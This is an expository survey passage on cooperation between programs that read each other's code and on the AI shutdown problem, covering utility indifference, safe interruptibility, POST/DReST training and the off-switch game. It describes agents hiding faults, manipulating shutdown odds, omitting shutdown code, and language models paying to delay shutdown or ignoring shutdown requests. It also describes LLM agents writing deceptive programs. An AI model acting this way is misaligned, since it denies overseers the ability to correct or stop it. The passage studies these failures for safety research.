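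The experiments tested whether neural networks can learn to cooperate in this way. Two networks played a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma in which an agent can cooperate to any degree. Each received −1 if both fully cooperated and −5 if both fully defected. The networks took turns adjusting to earn more against each other. In 26 runs from random starting points, they generally ended in defection.

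The researchers then added preliminary training, in which each network learned to do well against both a copy of itself and randomly generated opponents. After this, 26 of 28 runs reached a partly cooperative equilibrium, and the average payoff over all 28 was −2.77. The networks cooperated almost fully after the preliminary training but unlearned some of this cooperation when they played each other. The preliminary training matters because an agent benefits from cooperating with similar agents only if its opponent already does the same. So the experiments show that this kind of cooperation can partly survive selfish training, but not that selfish agents would discover it.

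### Beliefs about the opponent's program

Duclaux and colleagues give each program a probability distribution over a finite list of programs that its opponent might be. A *transparency map* specifies this distribution for every program the opponent could submit. A map that always assigns probability one to the true program gives full access to the code, while one that gives the same distribution whatever the opponent submits reveals nothing. With an intermediate map, a program might receive a distribution that puts 70% on FairBot and 30% on DefectBot.

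Whether this information can support cooperation depends on what a player can change without the opponent noticing. A player has *undetectable deviations* if, for every program π they might submit, every belief μ their program might receive and every action x, there is a program ρ such that:

- the opponent's program receives the same belief about ρ as about π, and
- ρ plays x when it receives μ.

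If both players have undetectable deviations, the program game has the same pure equilibrium outcomes (those in which the players don't randomise) as the ordinary game. Suppose that programs π₁ and π₂ are an equilibrium and play actions a₁ and a₂. Let x be player 1's best reply to a₂ in the ordinary game. Player 1 could submit a program that looks the same as π₁ to the opponent but plays x on the belief that π₂ produces. Player 2's program would receive the same input as before, so it would still play a₂. Player 1 can't gain from this switch because π₁ and π₂ are an equilibrium, so a₁ must also be a best reply to a₂. The same argument applies to player 2, so a₁ and a₂ are an equilibrium of the ordinary game. Conversely, every pure equilibrium of the ordinary game is also an outcome of the program game, because the players can submit programs that always play those actions.

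In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leaves only mutual defection. The programs might still learn a lot about each other, such as their programming language or who wrote them, but that information helps them cooperate only if it depends on how they will act.

Duclaux and colleagues apply the idea to testing. If a player sees only how the opponent's program behaves on certain test inputs, the opponent can submit a program that behaves well on those inputs and differently on all others. Tests can deter this only if the program can't distinguish them from the real interaction. GroundedFairBot depends on the same condition when it simulates its opponent.

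### Random error and hidden choice

A program's information about its opponent can be wrong by accident or because the opponent has arranged it. Duclaux and colleagues use payoffs of 2 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, 3 for a lone defector and −1 for the player it exploits. Suppose that, with these payoffs, player 2 submits FairBot and player 1's program reads its code. Before the game, a fault replaces FairBot with DefectBot with probability e, and player 1's program can't detect whether this has happened.

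If player 1 also submits FairBot, it cooperates because of the displayed code it reads. Player 1 then earns 2 if there is no fault and −1 if there is, for an average of 2(1 − e) − e = 2 − 3e. If player 1 submits DefectBot instead, player 2's side defects with or without the fault, and player 1 earns 0. FairBot is the better choice whenever e is below 2/3. For example, if the displayed code is wrong 60% of the time, player 1 earns an average of 0.2 with FairBot.

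Now suppose that player 2 can choose whether to make the replacement, and player 1's program still reads FairBot's source code. If player 1 submits FairBot, it cooperates either way, so player 2 will always make the replacement, which earns 3 instead of 2. Player 1 can foresee this and expects to earn −1 by submitting FairBot, so it submits DefectBot, and the players no longer cooperate. This would happen even if nobody had ever made such a replacement before.

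Unlike a hidden choice, a random fault doesn't depend on what player 2 wants. If player 2 openly submitted a defector, player 1's FairBot would still respond by defecting. Hidden choice removes this response, because player 2 can change its action without changing the code visible to player 1's program.

Cooperation can survive even if a hidden replacement is only sometimes detected. If player 1's program detects the replacement with probability d and then defects, player 2 earns an average of 3(1 − d) by making it, which is no more than the 2 from mutual cooperation once d reaches 1/3. The two earlier constructions work for a similar reason. GroundedFairBot responds to a fraction 1 − ε of any defection, and an agent with a threshold of 1 defects half as often as an opponent who lowers their threshold slightly. Both respond often enough to make defecting unprofitable at the payoffs in those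 examples.

*Lean-Verified Handshake* (Ondras) considers agents that can't read each other's code. They commit to their actions through a trusted intermediary, whose properties Ondras verified in Lean. The approach works only if the intermediary's information is truthful. The results cover Stag Hunt games, where a player does best by cooperating if the others do. The intermediary therefore has to overcome the players' distrust, but the players have no incentive to exploit a cooperator, as they would in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

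### An experiment with eight programs

Duclaux and colleagues also measured how much transparency a particular set of programs needs. The set contained DupocBot, CupodBot, CooperateBot, DefectBot and four programs that simulate how their opponent acts against simple test programs. One of these four copies whatever its opponent does against CooperateBot.

Each program decides whether it would cooperate with each opponent that its belief allows. It cooperates if the probabilities of the opponents it would cooperate with add up to at least α, which Duclaux and colleagues call its *caution*. Suppose a program believes that its opponent is DupocBot with probability 0.5, CooperateBot with probability 0.3 and DefectBot with probability 0.2, and would cooperate with only the first two. It cooperates at a caution of 0.8 but not at 0.9. Under this rule, DupocBot loses its guarantee against exploitation,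 because it may cooperate with an opponent that turns out to be DefectBot.

The level of transparency is the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three bits, so a signal with a level of 0.48 provides 1.44 bits. Duclaux and colleagues compared two kinds of transparency map. Behavioural maps give more probability to programs that act like the true opponent, while syntactic maps give more to programs with similar code.

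At a caution of 0.8 with behavioural signals, every equilibrium is mutual defection when transparency is 0.47. At 0.48, an equilibrium with full cooperation appears. The lowest levels at which full cooperation is an equilibrium are:

| Caution | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
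| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

More cautious programs need more transparency, and programs that require certainty need full transparency. The type of signal also matters. Less cautious programs need less transparency with syntactic signals than with behavioural ones, while the reverse holds at 0.8 and 0.9.

Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level of behavioural transparency, so Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs that earn more become more common. At or above the threshold, every population reached full cooperation. Below it, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they kept cycling.

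These thresholds depend on how the programs use their information. Whenever transparency is above zero, a program's belief gives the true opponent the highest probability, because no two of the eight programs have the same code or act alike against all eight. A program that assumed it was facing the most likely candidate would identify every opponent correctly, even at a transparency of 0.01. The programs defect at low transparency because they add up probabilities, not because deviations are undetectable.

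The results also depend on the open question about proof length that affects DupocBot's match against CupodTrollBot. Duclaux and colleagues assume that programs can't find the disputed proofs within their limits. If programs can find them, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold. At the higher caution levels, cooperation also appears in some ranges of low transparency and disappears again as transparency rises past them.

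### Language models as readers

A language model can read a program without proving anything about it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes a practical form of program equilibrium that uses language models as approximate interpreters of an opponent's code.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models can predict a program's behavior from its code. They collected 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked models whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model they tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered correctly for about 88% of the programs when the researchers had removed the comments and disguised the class names, and for about 84% when they had replaced every name with a meaningless string. Models did worse on programs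 that act randomly.

An error rate of 12% would be easy to tolerate if the errors were random, as in the FairBot example. But an opponent who knew which programs a model misreads could choose one of them, and its choice would then be almost hidden. The benchmark doesn't measure this risk, because nobody wrote its programs to deceive the model.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's second experiment included deception. Agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play each other in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and in a game about collecting coins on a grid. They could rewrite their programs over ten stages. Before each stage, they saw the opponent's program from the previous stage, so the code they studied could be out of date. The researchers told some agents simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to mislead their opponents where it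 helped, including through the way their code looked.

The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to use feints, but they didn't earn substantially more than their opponents. The agents told not to deceive relied heavily on countermeasures against exploitation and did most of the direct copying of opponents' strategies.

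## Making an agent indifferent to being shut down

An agent that can predict other agents can also predict its operators. If it expects them to switch it off, and it could achieve more of its goal by staying on, it has a reason to interfere. Researchers call an agent *corrigible* if it doesn't resist correction or shutdown. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. The threat doesn't stop the AI from misbehaving, because it can first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to being destroyed, so that it has no reason to interfere.

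### The correction term

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) studies this idea in a small model. The agent takes a first action, a₁. The programmers then press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent learns which from an observation, o. It then takes a second action, a₂. The agent has only a probability for each observation after each first action, not source code for the programmers or the world.

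There are two utility functions. U_N is the programmers' first attempt to specify their goals, and it may be flawed. U_S rewards safe shutdown. The problem is to combine them into a function U that makes the agent:

- shut down if the programmers press the button
- have no incentive to prevent them from pressing it
- have no incentive to press it or get them to press it
- build other agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands
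- otherwise maximise U_N

The obvious combination uses U_S if the programmers press the button and U_N if they don't. Suppose an agent running a factory notices a fault in itself. It can work openly, hide the fault or exaggerate it. If it stays on, U_N is 10 for working openly and 9 for hiding or exaggerating the fault, which both take some effort. The programmers press the button with probability 0.5 if the agent works openly, 0.1 if it hides the fault and 0.9 if it exaggerates it. U_S is 1 if the agent shuts down when they press the button and 0 if it doesn't.

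Working openly is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5, and hiding the fault is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2, so the agent hides it. A bigger reward for shutting down doesn't reliably help. If the reward were 20, exaggerating would be worth 18.9 and working openly only 15, so the agent would try to get itself switched off. A reward of exactly 10 would work here, but it would fail if the agent's prospects changed, for example by winning a lottery.

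Soares and colleagues therefore examine a correction, based on Armstrong's technique, that depends on what the agent has done:

U = U_N, if the programmers don't press the button

U = U_S + f(a₁), if they do

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

Here E[U_N | no press; a₁] is the average U_N the agent expects after action a₁, given that nobody presses the button. In the factory, f is 10 − 1 = 9 for working openly and 9 − 1 = 8 for the other two actions. Whether or not the programmers press the button, working openly is now worth 10 and hiding or exaggerating the fault is worth 9, so the agent works openly.

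Soares and colleagues prove that this agent shuts down after a press, because f is the same for every second action and so doesn't affect which one is best. They also prove that, before the observation, it values each first action at E[U_N | no press; a₁], so it won't accept even a small loss in this value to change the probability of a press. It acts exactly like an agent that maximises U_N and is certain that nobody will press the button.

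### Broken buttons and managed news

An agent that is certain nobody will press the button has no reason to keep the button working. Suppose the agent is writing control software for heavy machinery and can save a little time by leaving out the code that responds to the shutdown signal. Leaving it out raises U_N from 10 to 10.01. If the programmers then press the button, the machinery keeps running and U_S is −1,000 instead of 1. But f rises from 9 to 1,010.01, so the agent expects 10.01 even if the machinery runs out of control. It therefore leaves out the code. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent makes this choice however small the gain in U_N and however large the loss in U_S.

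The cause is the minus sign in f, which compensates the agent for any damage it does to U_S. A LessWrong page also called *Utility indifference* describes an earlier version with a similar offset and gives the rule of thumb "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function." Soares and colleagues think this failure will be hard to fix, because an agent that acts exactly like a U_N maximiser before a press can't also make sacrifices for its shutdown code. It is also unclear how large those sacrifices should be, since an agent that put preserving its shutdown code above everything else might waste resources checking it repeatedly.

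The other failure is that the agent may arrange to be shut down after bad luck. Suppose U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that only watches the toss expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the shutdown button on tails. Then the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so E[U_N | no press] is 10, and the agent builds the arm. An agent that can't reach its own button might commit to doing something destructive after bad luck, so that the programmers press it. It may also want to disable anything that would trigger a press after good luck, including the programmers' own habits.

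Soares and colleagues compare this with evidential decision theory, which critics accuse of managing the news, and suggest that counterfactual reasoning might help. In the counterfactual where something holds the button unpressed, the coin is still fair and both actions are worth 5. But the agent can only reason this way if it knows that the coin affects the button and not the other way round, so it needs a causal graph as well as probabilities.

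*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a newer construction that applies to any goal. The construction meets every condition on the list except the one about building other agents, which an extension addresses.

### Wrong probabilities and missed signals

The agent's probabilities in the 2015 model can come from any source, including experience. The agent can even be badly wrong about how often the programmers press the button. If it puts the chance at 5% instead of 50%, it still values working openly at 10, because both cases are worth the same, so their weights don't matter. The chance can't be 0% or 100%, though, because one of the averages in f would then be undefined. The utility indifference theorem in *Human Control* (2023) similarly requires the agent's prior to give some probability to every instruction that the human might issue.

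A mistake about consequences makes the agent less competent but leaves it indifferent to being shut down. If the agent wrongly believes that working openly earns 8, it hides the fault, which it expects to earn 9. It no longer maximises U_N, and the programmers still don't hear about the fault, even though the agent isn't trying to stay on.

The agent stops being indifferent if f is calculated from different probabilities than the agent uses to make decisions. This could happen if the programmers calculated f in advance, or if the agent can only estimate it roughly. If f is too low by 4 for every action, working openly is worth 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 8 and hiding the fault is worth 9 − 0.1 × 4 = 8.6, so the agent hides it. If f is too high by 4, the agent exaggerates the fault. An error leads to manipulation once it exceeds the value the agent loses by manipulating, divided by the change in the probability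 of a press. Here that threshold is 1/0.4 = 2.5. When the agent loses almost no value by manipulating, f has to be almost exact.

The timing of the compensation matters too. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a naive version that gives the agent whatever reward it would expect from the moment it reaches the button. Such an agent may still prefer a route that avoids the button.

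The definition of a press also has to cover every way of stopping the agent. Suppose that when the programmers stop the agent, they cut the power at the wall half the time, which leaves U_N at 0, but the definition covers only the button. If the agent works openly, there is a 0.5 chance that it keeps running and earns 10, and a 0.25 chance of a power cut. The chance that nobody presses the button is therefore 0.75, and the average U_N in those cases is 5/0.75 = 6.67. The same calculation for hiding the fault gives 8.1/0.95 = 8.53, so the agent again has an incentive to avoid being stopped. If the programmers use a signal the agent can ignore, such as a spoken order, and the definition leaves it out, the agent keeps working.

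| | Work openly | Hide the fault | Exaggerate it | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 5.5 | 8.2 | 1.8 | Hide |
| Exact correction | 10 | 9 | 9 | Work openly |
| Correction 4 too low | 8 | 8.6 | 5.4 | Hide |
| Correction 4 too high | 12 | 9.4 | 12.6 | Exaggerate |
| Power cuts left out of the definition | 6.67 | 8.53 | 1.64 | Hide |

The indifference result requires a complete definition of the event and a correction that matches the agent's beliefs, but it doesn't require the environment's source code or even that those beliefs be accurate.

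### Learners that ignore interruptions

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) considers agents that start without a model of their environment and learn while people keep interrupting them. Newspapers called the result Google's "big red button". *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) calls that name misleading, because installing a kill switch is easy and the hard part is training an agent that doesn't learn to avoid it.

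In Orseau and Armstrong's example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person has to shut it down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner would rather have it carry in the boxes.

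Orseau and Armstrong solve the problem by treating an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour instead of an event in its environment. When the operator presses the button, an override chooses the agent's actions for a while. An agent is *safely interruptible* if, despite these overrides, its own policy eventually does as well as the best policy for a world without interruptions.

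Q-learning, a standard algorithm, has this property already. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-term value of taking action a in state s. After earning a reward r and reaching a new state s′, it moves the estimate towards

r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) for any action a′)

where γ is a discount on future rewards. The formula uses the best next action, whatever the agent actually does next, so an override in s′ doesn't lower the estimate. A similar algorithm, Sarsa, uses the value of the action that the agent really takes next. If an override forces a bad action, Sarsa learns that s′ is a bad place to be.

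In one of Orseau and Armstrong's examples, the discount factor γ is 0.5. An agent can stay in a safe state and earn 0.9 per step, or move to a second state and earn 1. In the second state it can earn 1 again, unless an interruption forces it to take an action that earns 0. Without interruptions, moving is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. If the agent is interrupted at least half the time in the second state, moving is worth at most 1.75. Sarsa therefore learns to stay, which avoids interruptions, while Q-learning still learns to move. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its updates use an action drawn from its own policy in place of the forced one.

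Neither Q-learning nor the modified Sarsa has to recognise an interruption, so neither needs a correct definition of "pressed". But the interruption must work by overriding the agent's actions. If a person picks up the robot and carries it indoors, its environment has changed, and Q-learning will learn to stay indoors like any other learner. This is similar to the factory case, where power cuts fell outside the definition.

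These proofs assume a finite environment in which the agent can always get from any state to any other. Orseau and Armstrong also give a result for all computable deterministic environments. Their agent, adapted from work by Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter, acts optimally for the first environment on a list of them that fits its history, and occasionally explores at random for a while. The result assumes realizability, because the true environment must be on the list, though the agent doesn't need to know which one it is. The agent is also uncomputable. Its shortfall from the best policy tends to zero only on average over time, so it may still do badly on occasion.

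All of these guarantees hold only in the limit, and they don't bound how long the agent will take to stop avoiding interruptions. The agent must also keep exploring forever. Q-learning, for example, has to try every action in every state infinitely often, including the dangerous ones. Constant interruptions could keep the agent from exploring enough, so when the button is pressed, the override takes effect with a probability that only gradually approaches one. In the result for computable environments, this probability at step t is 1 − 1/log(t + 1), so the agent still ignores about 7% of presses after a million steps and 5% after a billion.

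Like the agent in the 2015 model, a safely interruptible agent learns to act as if no interruption will come, so it has no reason to disable the button, but also none to repair it or prepare for its use. Orseau and Armstrong note that an agent whose operators interrupt it at 2 a.m. every night should finish or secure its work beforehand, and that getting it to do so may require a completely different solution. They also leave open whether methods that adjust a policy directly, instead of learning the values of actions, can easily be made safely interruptible.

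### No preference about when to stop

Utility indifference and ordinary reinforcement learning both rely on the assumption that one can rank every pair of outcomes on a single scale. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) drops this assumption and proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a *trajectory* is a possible life of the agent, from start to shutdown. Such an agent may prefer a life with more paperclips to an equally long life with fewer, but it has no preference between any two lives of different lengths.

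Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and it lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. A person might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. We can't represent these preferences by giving each flavour a single number, because pistachio's number would have to equal those of both mints, which must differ. Preferences like these are *incomplete*.

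A realistic agent can't choose the length of its life, only shift the odds. Thornley assumes that a competent agent that lacks a preference between outcomes won't give anything up to change their probabilities. For example, someone who chooses flavours at random won't bribe the seller to rig a wheel that picks one. Together with POST, this assumption implies *Neutrality*, under which the agent never gives anything up to make a longer or shorter life more likely. A POST agent that satisfies Neutrality therefore wouldn't decide at random whether to resist shutdown when resisting requires a sacrifice.

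In Thornley's main example, an agent that cares only about paperclips can allow or resist shutdown:

| | Shutdown after one step | Shutdown after two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10% chance) |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) |

Resisting shutdown yields 1.8 paperclips on average and allowing it yields only 1.2, so an ordinary maximiser resists. The neutral agent compares the options separately for each length and allows shutdown, because that is better at both lengths. Resisting nearly always uses time or energy the agent could have spent on its goal, so Thornley expects most real cases to look like this one.

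Neutrality doesn't determine the choice when one option is better for a short life and another for a long one. Thornley derives a stronger rule for these cases, under which the agent adds up the expected utilities for each length and ignores how likely each length is. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 now and nothing later, or nothing now and $3 later. Adding the earnings in a short life to those in a long one gives 1 + 1 = 2 for the first option and 0 + 3 = 3 for the second, so the agent chooses the second, even though it might shut down before earning the $3.

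### What a neutral agent has to know

A neutral agent doesn't need the environment's source code, and it can be wrong about how likely it is to shut down early. It would make the same choice if the percentages in the paperclip table were replaced with any others strictly between 0 and 100. But it must never be certain about whether it will shut down early. If it believed that resisting made early shutdown impossible, the two options would no longer have the same possible lengths, and the argument for Neutrality wouldn't apply. Thornley argues that competent agents avoid such certainty because no evidence could correct it.

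The agent must also estimate what it will achieve in a life of each length, and these estimates can depend on its choice. Suppose it reasons that if it resists and survives, it must be powerful, and so would make 10 paperclips in the longer life instead of 2. The totals are then 4 for allowing shutdown and 10 for resisting, so it resists. Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would choose a feeble attempt. In his example, a feeble attempt raises the agent's chance of surviving the first step from 10% to 10.01%. This reply is reassuring if the agent's estimates follow this pattern, but Neutrality doesn't guarantee that they will.

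### Training experiments

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) introduced a training method called DReST. The agent faces the same task many times without remembering its earlier choices, and its reward shrinks each time it repeats a trajectory length. Since it can't deliberately alternate between lengths, it does best by choosing one at random and then performing as well as possible within that length.

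The first experiments used simple learners in small grid worlds. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended them to neural networks and language models. In the grid worlds, agents collect coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. The researchers scored neutrality from 0, for always choosing the same episode length, to 1, for choosing evenly between two. On new grid worlds, agents trained with DReST scored about 0.75 and conventionally trained agents scored 0. The DReST agents also collected 74% of the coins available for the length they had chosen, while the conventionally trained agents collected 64% to 67%. The researchers suspect that random choice reduced overfitting.

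An earlier version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reported that DReST roughly halved the language models' probability of paying to influence shutdown, from 0.62 to 0.30 in one model and from 0.42 to 0.23 in another. The researchers later found that the order of the answer options had partly caused these results. In October 2026, they reported new experiments with four models, in which they randomised the order and let the models reason before answering.

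In the updated *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, the training prompts let a model choose when to shut down and whether to do better or worse work. After DReST training, the models scored between 0.65 and 0.88 for neutrality on new tasks. A model that chose perfectly evenly would score about 0.90 because of the small number of answers per prompt. The trained models still nearly always chose the better work.

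The main test was a kind of choice that the models hadn't seen in training. In one prompt, a model has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, which it can reduce to 25% by spending time on a script. This lowers the quality of its work from 3 to 1 if it shuts down early and from 9 to 7 if it shuts down late, but raises the expected score from 5.10 to 5.50. A neutral agent declines. The table gives the percentage of answers in which models paid for a later shutdown, including a follow-up test in which the typical gain was only 0.4 points:

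| | Main test, conventional training | Main test, DReST | Small gains, conventional training | Small gains, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0 | 67.7 | 70.9 | 44.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4 | 93.4 | 90.7 | 73.4 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1 | 66.2 | 75.7 | 48.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4 | 75.4 | 92.9 | 71.2 |

DReST made every model less likely to accept worse work in order to influence shutdown, but on the main test all four still did so in about two-thirds of their answers or more. The training seems to have done more than make the models more random. When influencing shutdown improved the work for at least one length and harmed it for neither, the trained models still did it 95% to 100% of the time. Two of the models also fell below 50% on the small gains, which random answers couldn't have caused.

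These results are a problem for the step from POST to Neutrality. The models had learned to choose almost at random between trajectory lengths, yet they usually gave something up to change the odds of each length. Thornley expects competent agents not to do this, but these models would have to be trained directly not to.

### The price of neutrality

Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that neutral agents sacrifice too much performance. He compares them to a tax dodger who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be better off not having paid. The dodger ignores that paying makes jail less likely, and a neutral agent similarly ignores its influence on how long it will run. If a short run yields 1 coin and a long run yields 101, an agent that chooses evenly between them averages 51 coins, 50 fewer than if it always chose the long run. This loss grows without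 limit as the long run becomes more valuable.

Thornley answers the charge of bad reasoning by contrasting the agent with a tax dodger, who prefers freedom without the money to jail with it. A POST agent has no preference between lives of different lengths. This makes the agent coherent, but its user may well have the preference it lacks. In the prompt about the script, the neutral answer loses the user 0.4 points on average.

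Thorstad also doubts that the sacrifice is necessary. An agent that cares about what people want will treat a shutdown request as evidence that continuing would do harm, which is also the idea behind the off-switch game. He discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which three of thirteen language models kept working through a shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. A prompt telling them to comply cut this to 0% and 2% in two of them, but only to 72% in the third. Later researchers eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining more clearly how to comply. This is good evidence that unclear instructions caused much of the resistance. But Thornley intends POST as a safeguard for agents that have learned the wrong goals, and those agents may not care what people want.

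In the DReST experiments, a model chooses between described options and isn't interrupted during real work. *ShutdownMod* (2026) uses a more realistic test. It inserts a shutdown request into a recording of an agent's work and lets the agent check whether the request is valid before deciding to stop or continue.

Thornley concedes that POST doesn't stop an agent from creating other agents that resist shutdown, if doing so helps its goal enough for every possible length of its own life. Soares and colleagues found the same gap in utility indifference. Thornley expects most agents it creates to be exact copies, because copying is easy, and these would be neutral too. To make a capable agent that isn't neutral, the original would probably have to run a training process. It wouldn't spend resources hiding the training from its operators merely to avoid an early shutdown, so they would have a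 good chance of noticing.

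## The off-switch game and proofs that allow for error

Utility indifference and POST are both meant to stop an agent from caring whether it is shut down. The off-switch game instead gives an agent a reason to want its off switch to work. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers a robot that tries to maximise a human's utility but isn't sure what she wants. If she switches the robot off, that is evidence that it was about to do something she would dislike.

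### Deferring to a rational human

The robot is considering a single action, which is worth u to the human. She knows u, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act straight away, bypassing the off switch, which yields u.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can defer, by telling the human its plan and waiting. She either lets it go ahead, which yields u, or switches it off, which yields 0.

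A rational human lets the robot go ahead if u is at least 0 and otherwise switches it off. Deferring therefore yields u or 0, whichever is larger. This is never less than the robot would get by acting or by switching itself off, whatever u turns out to be, so it is never less on average either:

E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0)

If the robot thinks u could be positive or negative, deferring to the human is strictly better than acting or switching off, because acting would sometimes do harm that the human would have prevented, and switching off would sometimes give up a benefit.

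Suppose a gardening robot is considering cutting down a tree. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the owner wants the tree gone, in which case u = 10, and a 40% chance that she loves it, in which case u = −20. Cutting it down without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. Deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because she will stop the robot if she loves the tree.

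The proof requires the human's decision to depend on u. If the robot thinks she presses the switch at random, deferring is worth some fraction of E[u], which is never better than the better of the other two options. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a similar problem with an agent that treats its goal as settled. That agent sees human intervention as interference that carries no information about what it should do.

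### A human who makes mistakes

Now suppose the owner gives the wrong answer with probability e, whichever way she feels about the tree. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e

This is better than switching off as long as e is below 3/7, or about 43%. Above that, the robot switches itself off.

People may make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a human who approves an action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−u/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. If β is 10, the owner approves the cutting 73% of the time when she wants the tree gone and 12% of the time when she loves it. Deferring is then worth about 3.4. They also show that if the robot's belief about u is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², deferring beats the next best option by σ²r − |μ|c, where r is the average rate at which the chance of approval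 rises with u, and c is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and kinds of irrationality, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

A robot that is surer of what the human wants tolerates fewer mistakes. In the tree example, the highest error rates at which it still defers are:

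| Robot's credence that the owner wants the tree gone | Best alternative to deferring | Highest tolerable error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Switch off (0) | 42.9% |
| 80% | Cut it down (4) | 33.3% |
| 95% | Cut it down (8.5) | 9.5% |
| 99% | Cut it down (9.7) | 2.0% |
| 100% | Cut it down (10) | 0% |

Sometimes we want this, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But it also means that the robot can stop deferring as it learns. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) discusses a dispute about this between MIRI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. MIRI worries that an agent that has already learned everything it can about human preferences gains nothing from further correction.

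An agent that has learned those preferences correctly has less need of correction, but an agent that has become certain of something false also stops deferring. Even an agent that knows exactly what a human values may lack some fact about the world that the human knows.

### What the robot has to get right

The robot doesn't need the world's source code. The number u already includes every consequence of cutting down the tree, so the argument hardly depends on the physics of trees and saws. The robot needs to know what its three options do, and to have a good prior over u and a good model of the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that u is drawn from the robot's prior.

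If the human never errs and the robot knows this, the robot will defer even with a badly wrong prior, as long as that prior gives some probability to both signs of u. The prior matters much more once the human can make mistakes. Suppose the owner errs 5% of the time, and the robot is 99% sure that she wants the tree gone when the true chance is 60%. The robot cuts the tree down without asking and gets −2 on average, while deferring would have averaged 5.3.

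A wrong model of the human also leads to worse outcomes. If the robot thinks a perfectly reliable owner answers at random, it switches itself off and gives up an average of 6. If it thinks an owner who answers at random is perfectly reliable, it defers and averages −1. Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot extremely unsure of everything, because it would then be easy to correct but not very useful.

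Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* examines robots whose models exclude the truth. In one game, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the human values. In 10% of games, a programmer has made a sign error that makes the robot think the risky action is worth 2 or 54. A robot with this error takes the risky action whatever it learns about the human's values, and it ignores an instruction to shut down. It therefore loses 50 in 5% of all games, which lowers the average by 2.5. The other games can't make up for this loss, because none is worth more than 2.

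The faulty robot is still unsure what the human values and still treats her orders as evidence, but the deference theorem doesn't apply to it because every hypothesis it considers contains the same error. *Corrigibility Transformation* makes a related objection, that the theorem assumes an AI that is already trying to maximise a human's utility, and building such an AI is an open problem.

One proposed safeguard has the robot obey every order for a trial period while it tests whether its model predicts those orders. If the model fails, the robot keeps obeying. Carey describes an error that this test would miss, in which the robot's software treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. During the trial, the robot predicts the human's choices perfectly, but afterwards it always performs the bad action. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will not shut down after the trial.

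Carey prefers a small, verified module that shuts the system down even if the rest of the software is faulty. In the game with the sign error, a hard-coded shutdown means the human gets 1 when the robot works properly and 0 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.9. The module depends on far fewer things being right than a whole prior does, although the robot must also have no incentive to avoid or remove it.

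### When the robot has private information

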